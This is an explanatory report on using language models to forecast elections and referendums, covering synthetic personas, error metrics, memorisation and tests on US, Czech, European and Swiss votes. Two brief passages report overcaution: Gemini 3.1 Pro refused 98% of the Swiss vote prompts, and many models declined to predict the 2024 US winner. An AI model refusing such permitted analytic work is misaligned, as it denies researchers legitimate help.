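# Can language models predict how groups of people will vote on or respond to proposals?

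## What is being predicted, and how accuracy is measured

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives (the prompt). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Researchers and polling firms now use them to predict how people will vote, or what they will think of a policy, before a survey or in place of one. Much of this work goes back to *Out of One, Many*, in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short first-person descriptions of real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with the participants' own. The answers matched closely enough that they proposed "silicon samples" as a cheap way to explore opinion before interviewing anyone, once researchers have checked the model on the topic being studied.

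A town of 1,000 voters, for example, is about to decide whether to rezone a disused factory site for apartments. A hundred voters live on the streets beside the site and 900 live elsewhere in the town. Before it settles the final text, the council wants to know whether the proposal will pass and why some residents will vote against it. The title of Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners* (December 2026) suggests that local land-use votes can go badly for planners. Forecasts for such cases are already on sale. Synthetic Users' marketing piece *Reading a Town Hall Before It Happens* claims that the people who come to a public meeting are an intense minority, and that a simulation lets a city hear everyone else beforehand.

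The council's request contains four questions: whether the plan passes, by what margin, how each group divides, and what reasons people give. A forecast can get one right and another wrong. Predictions of 40% and 49% support both mean defeat, but a council might drop the plan in the first case and amend it in the second. A narrow defeat can come from lukewarm support across the whole town or from one neighbourhood that is four to one against. The remedy also depends on people's reasons, since taking off a floor can address neighbours' objections to the height of the buildings but not their fear of higher rents.

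Researchers have tested the question about reasons much less than the others. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that simulate people with language models. Only 11 collected any free-text answers, and only 4 relied mainly on them. The rest offered a fixed list of options, so they could not capture objections that the list's writer had not thought of.

### Three ways of asking a model

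The simplest method is a direct forecast, in which the user describes the proposal and the electorate and asks the model what percentage each option will receive. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) studied such forecasts from the 2024 American presidential campaign. The prompt told each model to predict how voters would answer an exit-poll question, such as whether their opinion of Kamala Harris was favourable, and to assign a percentage to each possible answer. Only some of the models could search the internet.

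That difference affects what a good score means. A model that finds a poll and repeats its figure is reporting what people told a pollster. Cutting off internet access does not fully solve the problem, because the training text also contains polls and expert forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this "piggybacking" on human forecasts. Piggybacking is fine for someone who only wants an accurate number. But nobody has polled the town about its factory site, so a success that relied on dozens of national polls is weak evidence that the method would work there.

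The second method uses synthetic respondents. The user gives the model a persona, which is a description of a real or invented person, and asks it to answer as that person would. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, a report for the survey company Verasight, built 1,500 personas from people who had just taken a real poll. Each persona included age, gender, race, education, income, place of residence, ideology and party. The prompt then gave the question and the permitted answers, and the model had to return one of those answers word for word. Repeating this for every persona produced a synthetic sample that Morris could compare with the real one.

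One of his questions, similar to the town's, was whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. Among the real respondents, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to leave them alone and 29% did not know. The synthetic respondents split 59% to 41% in favour of limiting them, and none answered "don't know".

A synthetic sample also needs the right mix of people. The text that models learn from over-represents some kinds of people and hardly mentions others, so the user takes the mix from a census, a voter register or a representative survey. Predicted support is the average of the model's estimates for each group, weighted by the group's share of the population. In a vote, turnout matters as well. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) asked for each Czech persona's probability of voting and probability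 of choosing each party, and multiplied them. Suppose one resident has a 60% chance of favouring the rezoning and a 30% chance of turning out, while another has a 40% chance of favouring it and an 80% chance of turning out. Their average support is 50%, but the expected votes are 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 for yes and 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60 for no, which puts support among votes cast at about 45%.

The third method simulates a meeting. The user writes a persona for each member, with a role and interests, such as a shopkeeper, a tenant from the street next to the site, or a council member who needs the tax revenue. The model writes an opening statement for each member. The program adds these statements to every member's prompt and asks for a reply. After a set number of rounds, each member votes and the program applies the decision rule, such as a simple majority. This method suits committees and juries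 better than large ballots whose voters never meet. It also adds a source of error, since the simulated discussion can change opinions in ways that a real one would not.

All three methods differ from asking a model how it would vote itself. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) took that approach, giving nine models the official texts of 48 Swiss federal votes and telling them to answer yes or no. A model's answer without a persona is its default position. This position may match the electorate's, but that does not make it a forecast, just as a resident who happens to side with the majority has not predicted the result. The default position can still affect prediction by pulling the model's forecasts about other people towards itself, which is one form of projection.

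### Measures of error

Individual accuracy is the share of persons whose own vote the model gets right:

individual accuracy = persons predicted correctly ÷ all persons

It requires a record of how each person voted, which in practice is what people reported in a survey. The other two basic measures compare percentages. In the formulas, p is actual support and p̂ is predicted support, both in per cent, and s is a group's share of the voters. The vertical bars mean that the sign is dropped.

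group error = |p̂ − p|, within one group

overall error = |s₁(p̂₁ − p₁) + s₂(p̂₂ − p₂) + …|, over all groups

Suppose group A is the town's 900 voters who live away from the site, group B is the 100 who live beside it, and everybody votes.

| | Voters | Actual support | Predicted support | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 50% | 48% | 2 points |
| Group B | 100 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
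| Whole town | 1,000 | 47% | 48.2% | 1.2 points (overall error) |

The 30-point error in group B almost disappears from the total. Group B is a tenth of the electorate, so its error adds only 3 points, and the error in group A is in the opposite direction and cancels 1.8 of those. The council would correctly expect a narrow defeat, but it would also believe that the people beside the site are evenly split, when 80 of the 100 are against the proposal.

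A model can predict most individual votes correctly and still get the totals wrong. The predicted totals could result from as few as 18 wrong predictions in group A and 30 in group B, which would leave 952 of 1,000 voters correctly predicted. A model can also get the total right with poor individual predictions. In a town split 500 to 500, a model that got every voter wrong would still predict a 500 to 500 split, so its overall error would be zero.

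*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to simulate American voters in the 2020 election. Individual accuracy was about 85% and the overall error was 3.1 points, but the error for Native American voters was 13.5 points. That group had only 89 respondents, so the human data is also uncertain. Even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

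A forecasting error matters more when the vote is close. If actual support is 70%, a forecast that is off by three points gives 67% or 73%, and the proposal passes either way. If actual support is 51%, the same error can produce a forecast of 48%, which wrongly predicts defeat. Under a two-thirds rule, 68% is a close result. The winning side's share in Barmettler's 48 Swiss votes ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%, so a count of correctly predicted winners combines easy cases with very close ones.

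Some studies measure error in the margin between the two sides instead of in each side's share. With only two options, a three-point error in the share is a six-point error in the margin, so anyone comparing studies has to halve the margin error or double the share error.

For a series of votes, many studies report the root-mean-square error (RMSE). With e₁ to eₙ as the errors in n votes:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n]

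Because RMSE squares each error, large errors count for more. Four forecasts with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 7 points have an average error of 2.5 and an RMSE of 3.6, while four forecasts that are each off by 2.5 points score 2.5 on both measures. RMSE and the largest single error are therefore more useful than the average to someone who can tolerate small errors but not a very large one.

These figures show skill only when compared with a baseline, a simple rule that the model must beat. On a proposal with 80% support, the rule "everyone votes yes" is right about 80% of voters, so a model with an individual accuracy of 80% does no better than the rule. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses a series of increasingly sophisticated baselines. The first always predicts the most common answer to the question. The next predicts the most common answer among real people with the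 same demographic traits. After that come ordinary statistical models fitted to survey data.

In elections, the simple rule a language model has to beat is usually that people vote for their party. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) tested which facts about a voter a standard statistical model relies on by shuffling one fact at a time among the respondents. Shuffling party identification cut accuracy by about 31 points, roughly four times the loss from shuffling age, the next most important fact. A language model's high accuracy on voters with a declared party may therefore reflect little more than the party label in the persona. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a similar rule for choices between policy proposals in Brazil, where left-wing participants pick the proposal from Lula's programme and conservatives pick the one from Bolsonaro's.

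Some baselines are too strong for a fair comparison. For members of the European Parliament, *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a baseline that assigns each member the majority position of their political group on that same vote. Nobody knows that position beforehand unless the groups announce their line, so the baseline works better as a ceiling than as a competing forecast. The town's rezoning has no party line, so the sensible baseline there would be the result of the last comparable vote.

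### Past votes, future votes and memory

Each of these scores needs a real result to compare with, and the date that result became public matters a great deal. Most studies are replays, meaning that the vote was over and its result published before the developer finished training the model. If the result came out before the training cutoff, the last date the training text covers, the model may give the right answer through memorisation, because the answer was in that text. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result of the 2021 Czech election, without personas, its party shares differed from the official ones by half a percentage point on average.

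A model can memorise clues to a result without having seen the result itself. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) points out that an event leaves many traces in later writing. For example, an article on the new government's first budget reveals who won the election. Even a faint trace inflates measured accuracy. To illustrate this with the paper's framework, suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives a proposal a 40% chance, and it passes. The Brier score, a common penalty for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, here (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

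The obvious remedies work poorly. Researchers can tell the model to ignore anything after a certain date, but *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which such instructions left a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance. They can also limit an internet search to old pages, but when Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology still ranked near the top, probably because the search engine reflects what became important later. Stated training cutoffs are also only approximate, so Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a margin of a few months or counting from the model's release date.

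Another check for memorisation compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and the model fails if its scores drop. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training text. Four of the five still failed. Models have more information about the months just before their cutoff, and their forecasts get worse for events further from it, with or without memorisation. The presence or absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence of whether a model memorised the answers.

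A forward test, in which researchers fix the prediction before the result exists, rules out a memorised result. For example, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* froze its forecasts for 14 races five weeks before election day. Forward tests are slow and yield few cases. Fourteen races on one day are also affected by the same national mood, so they provide less evidence than 14 independent trials. A model can still draw on polls in a forward test, so the natural baseline is the polling average from the date the forecast was fixed.

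The town could run its own forward test by writing down the predicted split in each group and the predicted objections before the ballot. The official count would then show which side won and by how much. Because the ballot is secret, the council would have to survey residents to find out how people on the streets beside the site voted, and why.

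## Tests on elections, past and upcoming

Most of the evidence on whether language models can predict a group's decision comes from elections. The official results are public, and large surveys record how thousands of people said they voted. Most of the tests use elections that have already happened.

### Replays of American presidential elections

Qi and colleagues simulated the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 with two models. They based their personas on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, using 3,793 from 2012, 1,978 from 2016 and 5,141 from 2020. All of the respondents had reported voting for one of the two main candidates. Each persona included the person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology on a seven-point scale, and how closely they followed politics, but not their party. The model then had to choose a candidate.

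One model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic offers only as an online service. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. Both had similar individual accuracy, between 79% and 85% depending on the year. Claude's group errors were as follows.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 82% | 83% | 85% |
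| Overall error | 2.6 points | 0.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Men | 8.5 too Republican | 9.4 too Republican | 10.6 too Republican |
| Women | 3.3 too Democratic | 8.6 too Democratic | 3.5 too Democratic |
| High-school education or less | 4.7 too Republican | 7.6 too Republican | 10.8 too Republican |

Claude's 2016 total was almost exactly right, but only because its errors for men and women were similar in size and opposite in direction. A campaign that used this simulation to decide which voters to visit would have badly misjudged both groups. Llama's errors for men and for less educated voters were in the same direction as Claude's in every election, and in 2016 they reached 13.7 points for men and 16.2 points for less educated voters.

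Errors for racial groups were less consistent. In 2020 both models were within a point for Black voters and about 14 points too Democratic for Native Americans, a group too small to analyse in the earlier surveys. For 2016, Qi and colleagues found no racial error in Claude's results that they could distinguish from chance. A correction for race based on one election might therefore not work for the next.

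To find where the errors came from, Qi and colleagues gave Claude a single fact about a voter, such as gender, and asked 20 times which candidate the voter would choose. Claude chose the same candidate every time, in effect assigning all men to one party and all women to the other. Adding the other five facts in a full persona weakens this stereotype but does not remove it.

### Attempts to correct the errors

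The obvious remedy is to run the same prompt several times and take the majority answer. A language model generates words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different votes. If this randomness caused the wrong votes, taking the majority would correct most of them. For example, if each answer had an independent 15% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers would be wrong only 2.7% of the time, and individual accuracy would rise from 85% to about 97%.

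Qi and colleagues asked the models about each voter five times, but taking the majority answer did not remove the errors, because it can't correct a mistake that a model repeats on every run. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. The largest racial error was statistically no different after five runs than after one.

Taking the majority answer across runs can also add error. If every member of a group has a 60% chance of voting Democratic and the model's answers match that exactly, the majority answer for each member tends to be Democratic as the number of runs grows. The predicted Democratic share then approaches 100%, whereas averaging the answers keeps it at 60%. In these tests, the runs agreed so often that switching between the two methods changed the largest group errors by at most 1.5 points.

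Qi and colleagues gave Claude a fairness instruction to consider individual factors such as ideology and not to under-represent the voting preferences of the person's racial or ethnic community. This raised Claude's largest racial error from 5.1 to 14.0 points for 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 points for 2020. The wording implies that people of one race share a voting preference, and Claude apparently responded by relying more on that stereotype. A version that put individual factors and community in separate parts of the prompt did less harm, but it also did not reduce the racial errors.

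The two-part prompt cut Llama's overall error for 2012 from 8.3 to 1.9 points, and its largest gender error from 12.7 to 5.4. This may be because the prompt moved every group towards the Democrats, and Llama had been too Republican across the board that year. In 2020, when Llama had no such general lean, the prompt brought no significant improvement in any group. Qi and colleagues also altered Llama's internal calculations, pushing them along a direction that separates white voters from others. That moved nearly all the affected votes to the Democratic candidate and raised the overall error from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

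Individual accuracy did not reflect any of this. With one exception, the new prompts changed it by 1.3 points or less, including the prompt that doubled an error for Native Americans.

Leaving some facts out of the persona did help. The figures below show the largest error in 2020 among the groups that the removed fact defines.

| Fact removed | Claude, before and after | Llama, before and after |
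|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 points | 4.9 → 3.8 points |
| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 points | 6.3 → 7.2 points |
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 points | 13.6 → 12.4 points |

Leaving out voters' gender improved both models' predictions, and leaving out education improved Claude's (Llama's change could be chance). Leaving out race increased the average error across racial groups by about 40% for both models, and Claude's prediction for Black voters went from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too Republican. The models probably gave gender too much weight, since men and women vote fairly similarly. Race probably mattered more because Black Americans vote very differently from white Americans of the same age, education and ideology, so the other facts cannot make up for leaving it out.

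This result is useful for people who build personas, because they commonly add as much detail as possible. But it is hard to apply to a new question, because Qi and colleagues learned which facts to remove by comparing the predictions with real votes. A town council with no earlier ballot on apartments cannot tell whether the model overuses age or home ownership.

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) took predictions from the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, rather than from the written answer. Across seven models and six national elections, this was sometimes more effective than using the written answer, and sometimes not. It also requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT do not give to customers.

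### More favourable replays, and what a replay leaves out

Models did better on the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, which was harder to predict because it had eight party lists instead of two candidates. Neruda and colleagues gave four OpenAI models personas based on 3,880 respondents to a Czech survey. Each persona included ten facts, such as region, income, living standard and interest in politics, but not the respondent's party or opinions on policy. The best models missed the parties' vote shares by about 2.5 percentage points on average, similar to the error of the main Czech polling firms in late summer before the vote.

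The models also reproduced the structure of the party system. In GPT-4o's answers, personas who were more likely to vote for the liberal alliance of Pirates and Mayors were less likely to vote for ANO, the populist party of Andrej Babiš (correlation −0.81). This fits a separate panel study that followed real voters through the campaign and found almost no movement between the two. GPT-4.1 could give the national result from memory to within half a point when asked directly, but that answer does not show how support for different parties is related.

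Still, the same memory is the main reason for caution. The training text of all four models runs at least two years past the election, so it includes analyses of who voted for whom. Neruda and colleagues say one explanation of their result is that every Czech election generates thousands of articles connecting age, education and income to party choice, and the models only had to compress them. An average error of 2.5 points is also large for small parties. Czech parties need 5% of the vote to enter parliament, so an error of that size can put a party on the wrong side of the threshold.

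However, personas can be inaccurate even when the model's training data includes the election result. In an early test, *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to predict votes in the 2017 German election, held years before the model's release. The prompts included each respondent's party ties and views on issues such as immigration, but the model still predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left. It did well on typical partisans and poorly on voters with several conflicting influences on their choice.

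Counting correctly predicted winners overstates how well simulations reproduce past elections. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, simulated the 2024 American presidential election with about 330,000 voters, one for every thousand real voters. They built the simulated voters from the profiles and recent posts of social media users. Their model, which returns a probability for each candidate instead of writing an answer, predicted the winner in 47 of 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.). An older version, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the votes, had predicted 46 correctly.

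Only six states voted for a different party in 2024 than in 2020, so the rule "every state votes as it did last time" gets 45 right. Both simulations beat that rule, the newer model's by two states and the older model's by one. Every version of the simulation overestimated Kamala Harris's vote share, by two to six points on average, and all four states the newer model got wrong were won by Donald Trump. The newer model's errors in vote share were about twice the older model's, but it could still call more states correctly because most states are not close.

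Replays also limit the model to people who are known to have voted, information that no forecaster has before an election. Qi and colleagues included only people who had voted for one of the two main parties, so neither model had to predict turnout, which is often the hardest part of forecasting. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, polls in the last three weeks had the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national vote for the House of Representatives, and the party was on course to win by about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of that error to turnout. In his analysis, the pollsters interviewed a politically representative set of people but misjudged which of them would vote.

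### Forward tests

The most careful forward test so far comes from those midterms, when Verasight used GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, to forecast 14 competitive Senate races. For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a table that divides the population into 21 million combinations of characteristics. It had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. The model estimated how likely each persona was to support each candidate. Verasight finalized the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with the polling averages from the same date.

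| 14 Senate races | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called | 9 | 10 |

These are errors in the margin between the candidates. In each candidate's share they come to about 4.2 and 3.2 points.

Most of the difference comes from the lean. The squared RMSE equals the squared average lean plus the squared scatter of the errors around it. Without the lean, the synthetic forecast's error would be √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points and the polling average's would be √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1. So the model ranked the 14 races almost as well as the polls did, but it did worse at estimating how far the whole country had moved.

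The 2024 calibration is a plausible cause. Trump won that election, and two years later the Democrats took the House easily and won a 56–44 majority in the Senate. When voters shift, personas that reproduce the last electorate are out of date, and the model has to infer the shift from whatever it knows about the new campaign. A poll can detect the shift by interviewing people again. The main objection to synthetic samples in *ai polls are fake polls*, an essay on the forecaster Nate Silver's website, is that they collect no new data about what people think, as a poll does. Ben Warner, the co-founder of Electric Twin, which sells synthetic samples, describes the task more narrowly in the same essay. His firm starts from a large amount of data on real people, for instance 5,000 of them, and predicts how they would answer another question.

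Verasight also compared its personas with the CNN Voter Poll, group by group. The personas usually got the direction of the divides between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but the divides were too small. The largest errors were among young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Personas for these groups contain little information about which candidate the person would support.

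Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially when synthetic ones do worse, and it was advertising the accuracy of its own human polls in the same month. But it fixed the forecasts in advance and describes its method publicly. A difference of one correctly predicted winner out of 14 is not meaningful, and with so few races, all on the same day, the difference in RMSE could shrink or grow in another year. The direction of the lean could even reverse in an election that moves towards the Republicans.

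The scores also use returns as of November 5, when some states were still counting, so final counts could change both RMSEs. The 1.9-point gap between the two average leans would stay the same because it depends only on the two forecasts.

The polling average was a weak benchmark in 2026, too. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) lists races in which even the final averages had the wrong candidate ahead, including South Carolina's Senate race. Some pollsters were much more accurate than others. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) calculated that the last polls in the six closest Senate races missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena and 7.15 points for Emerson. These polls came much later in the campaign than Verasight's forecast, so the figures are not directly comparable, but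 they show that a good late poll can be far more accurate than the polling average that the synthetic forecast failed to match.

An academic forecast of the same midterms, *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), erred in the other direction. It estimated a national Democratic lead of 18.7 points, against 8.7 in the polling average. The researchers gave their personas invented biographies and memories of major events, and let some of them read news. Each persona then answered questions about turnout and then about the candidates, following a series of steps modelled on how people answer surveys. The researchers statistically adjusted the answers to produce estimates for the country and for each House district.

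The simulation by Jonaitis and colleagues did about as well as the polls. The Democrats' actual lead was about 14 points, which the simulation overestimated by roughly 5 points and the polling average underestimated by roughly 5. Jonaitis and colleagues had treated the ten-point gap between the two as a sign of leftward bias, so the result makes their forecast look better than that suggested. However, one national figure is very little evidence, and the method could have come close by luck. Adding biographies and news moved the personas towards the Democrats compared with a version that used only demographic facts. That was the right direction in 2026, but the test doesn't show whether the personas were responding to the campaign or whether more text simply brings out more of the model's own lean.

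The errors in these tests favored different parties, so they do not show a constant partisan bias that a user could subtract. Duan and colleagues got too many votes for Harris, and Jonaitis and colleagues got too many for the Democrats in 2026. Verasight's forecast and Claude's totals for 2012 and 2020 were too Republican. The direction of the error seems to depend on the personas and the calibration as well as on the model.

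The results are worse outside the United States. In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave three models background information on 26,000 eligible voters and asked how each would behave in the 2024 European Parliament elections. They varied the language of the prompt and the amount of information in it. The predictions largely failed to match the official results. Accuracy also varied by country and language, and the models needed detailed information about each person's attitudes to do reasonably well.

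The Czech replay and the European study both involve many parties and languages other than English, but the Czech models had training text about the election they were simulating, while the European study treated the vote as a future event. Turnout also matters a great deal in the European study, because about half of those eligible do not vote in European elections. The need for data on attitudes is also a practical problem, because a census records a population's age, sex and education but not its views on immigration or the European Union. A forecaster would have to survey people to learn those views, and could use the same survey to ask how they intend to vote.

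### Direct forecasts and vendors' tests

Direct forecasts have a better record on the simple question of who wins when the model can read the polls. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to consult polls, betting markets and his own forecasting model two weeks before the 2026 midterms. All ten correctly predicted that the Democrats would win the House and the Senate. When he withheld the polls, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate.

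It was an informal experiment for a newsletter, and the ten chatbots read the same few websites, so their forecasts were not independent. But it separates the accuracy chatbots get from polls from the accuracy they have without them, which most tests mix together. With the polls, the chatbots only agreed with everyone else. On the eve of the election, the two main betting markets gave the Democrats about a 76% chance of winning the Senate, according to *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), which also grades Morris's own forecasting model. Without the polls, most of the chatbots got the Senate wrong.

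Parikh and colleagues found that the models they followed during the 2024 campaign put Kamala Harris's favourability 10% to 40% above the polls, and that searching the web did not correct this.

Many models would not predict the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, presumably because of their safety training. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) instead asked them to predict exit-poll answers, then calculated the vote shares those answers implied. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 50% of all voters will name a certain issue as important. If h is Harris's share of a two-candidate vote, then 0.7h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.5, which gives h = 60%. The calculation works only if the three predictions are consistent, and for many models they were not. The researchers had to force some of the implied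 shares to be non-negative and add up to 100% before they made sense.

Companies that sell synthetic polls have begun to announce tests on upcoming elections. Civly chose seven contested congressional primaries in New York, six Democratic and one Republican, for what dbarkhuff's *Predicting Political Outcomes* calls the first public test of the company's synthetic polling. Primaries are a good test because all the candidates belong to the same party, so a model cannot succeed by matching each voter to a party label, and there are often few polls to draw on. A buyer would learn more from a published score for those seven races than from another correctly predicted general election.

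### Why elections are the easy case

Party loyalty accounts for most of the accuracy of these predictions. In the original silicon-sample study, GPT-3, a weak model by current standards, matched about 90% of respondents' reported votes using personas that stated each person's party. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is several generations newer, reached 85% in the test by Qi and colleagues, where the personas left party out. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that including party improves accuracy more than years of progress in the models. The shuffling experiment on ordinary statistical models supports this, since party identification mattered most there too.

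The failures have the same explanation. GPT-3.5 could predict the votes of German partisans but not those of voters with mixed motives. Verasight's personas were least accurate for independents and for people who had skipped the previous election. In Europe, where a dozen parties may compete and party labels differ in every country, background facts alone were not enough to predict votes.

Neruda and colleagues call elections a uniquely favourable test because the outcome is a choice from a short list, and journalists and academics have spent decades writing about which kinds of people choose what. They warn that success on elections does not mean the method will work on subjects that people discuss less, such as trust in institutions, which they regard as the real test.

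A vote on rezoning a factory site is harder to predict because almost nobody outside the town has written about the proposal, and Democrats and Republicans are on both sides of it. Nearly every voter in the town is therefore hard to predict in the same way as the independents, the group Verasight's personas got most wrong.

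## Tests on referendums and single proposals

A referendum lacks most of what makes an election predictable. People vote Yes or No on a text that many had never heard of a year earlier, and neither option has a party label. Quinlan, Lewis-Beck and Qvortrup (2025), in *Forecasting Referendums*, add that late swings are probably more common than in elections and that parties can line up in unfamiliar ways. When Ireland voted on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in 2009, the traditional rivals Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael both campaigned for Yes, so knowing which of them a voter supported was little help in predicting that person's vote.

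Polls can be badly wrong too. A week before Ireland's spring 2024 referendums on family and care, polls showed both proposals passing, but voters rejected both by large margins. A chatbot that looked up the polls would have made the same mistake. Quinlan and colleagues tried a statistical model based on the economy, the main governing party's support at the last election, the type of proposal and how much of parliament backs it. It uses no polls or AI. In tests on 42 Irish referendums since 1968, it predicted the correct result 68% to 79% of the time.

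Swiss voters, who vote on national proposals up to four times a year, can depart widely from their parties' recommendations. According to the database Swissvotes, parties with 67.5% of the vote at the previous election supported a pension reform put to voters in September 2024, but about 67% voted against it. Party alliances also change with the subject. On a 2026 law to tax married couples as individuals, the Social Democrats and Greens sided with the free-market Liberals against the right-wing Swiss People's Party and the Centre, according to Swissvotes.

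The wording of a proposal also affects how people vote. In March 2026, 46% of Swiss voters supported an initiative called "Cash is freedom", while 73% supported the official counter-proposal on the same subject. Turnout was 66% in November 2021 and 38% in February 2025, so the group of people who vote changes from one proposal to the next.

Even the last comparable vote can be a poor predictor. The Swiss narrowly rejected a rise in value-added tax to fund state pensions in 2017, then accepted one in 2022 with 55% in favour. Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise* (2026) reports that they rejected another in November 2026. The details differed each time, but a forecast that repeated the previous result would have been wrong in both 2022 and 2026.

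### Forty-eight Swiss votes

The 48 federal votes in Barmettler's study took place between March 2021 and March 2026. For each one, all voters receive an official booklet with a summary, background, arguments on both sides and the government's recommendation. The nine models were given this text in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. The input was either the summary alone, the summary with background, or the full text with the arguments.

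The main comparison uses the German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of them, which left eight models. In the table, a vote is close if the winning side had at most 55% and decisive if it had more than 60%.

| | Agreed with the result | Close votes (13) | Decisive votes (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85.1% | 69.2% | 96.2% |
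| Command A | 79.2% | 53.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.9% | 61.5% | 70.4% |
| Mistral Large | 70.8% | 53.8% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 38.5% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.4% | 53.8% | 74.1% |
| *Baseline: the government's recommendation* | *72.9%* | *46.2%* | *85.2%* |

The bottom row is the baseline. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, opposed all 21 popular initiatives, which are constitutional amendments that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. It supported the other 27 proposals, which Parliament had passed. Voters followed its advice on 35 of the 48 proposals.

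Anyone could apply this baseline before a vote without reading the proposal, by predicting No for an initiative and Yes for anything from Parliament. It also works over a much longer period. According to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's counts for 1848 to 2024, voters accepted 299 of 452 referendums on Parliament's measures and rejected 208 of 234 initiatives. The baseline would have been right about 74% of the time, though the categories overlap slightly.

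Four of the eight models beat the rule, though Command A beat it by only three votes. Llama tied with the rule, and the other three did worse. DeepSeek agreed with the Federal Council on 89% of the votes, so its score is roughly what it would get by always siding with the government. Of the 13 close votes, the government won only 6, and DeepSeek matched the result in 5.

Grok and Mistral had a different problem, which was that they answered No to most of the proposals (94% for Grok and 83% for Mistral). Each model's rate was similar whether a Yes would have moved policy in a progressive or a conservative direction. Barmettler reads this as aversion to change. Since voters rejected 26 of the 48 proposals, always answering No would have scored 54%, not far below Grok's 60%.

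However, the totals imply that the few Yes answers from these two models, three from Grok and eight from Mistral, were all on proposals that passed. Mistral's No answers were right only 26 times out of 40. Someone using such a model to screen proposals would therefore learn very little from a No, though a Yes could be informative.

### What a score of 98% measures

The models gave their default positions rather than forecasts, so the study contains no predicted percentages and no estimates for any group of voters. A campaign therefore can't use GPT-5.4's score to work out how large its lead is or who opposes it.

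The close votes suggest that the score reflects more than political judgement. In this period, narrow majorities banned face coverings and rejected a climate law, both victories for the right. They also rejected a motorway expansion, a victory for the left, and approved an electronic identity card with 50.4% of the vote. A voter with consistent political views would have been on the losing side several times. GPT-5.4 and Claude each matched 12 of the 13 results, which would happen about once in 600 attempts by tossing a coin.

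The obvious explanation is memorisation, since news coverage of most of these votes was available before the newest models came out. Barmettler calls this the most serious problem for the comparison with results. A model could also be unusually good at predicting what the average Swiss voter will accept, but a test on past votes can't distinguish that from memorisation.

Barmettler's main check for memorisation compares votes held before and after each model's release. Only two models had at least eight votes after their release. Command A, released in March 2025, agreed with 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones. Llama, released in April 2025, agreed with 75% of the earlier results and 62.5% of the later ones. Neither drop is statistically significant, which Barmettler takes as evidence that memorisation doesn't fully explain the agreement.

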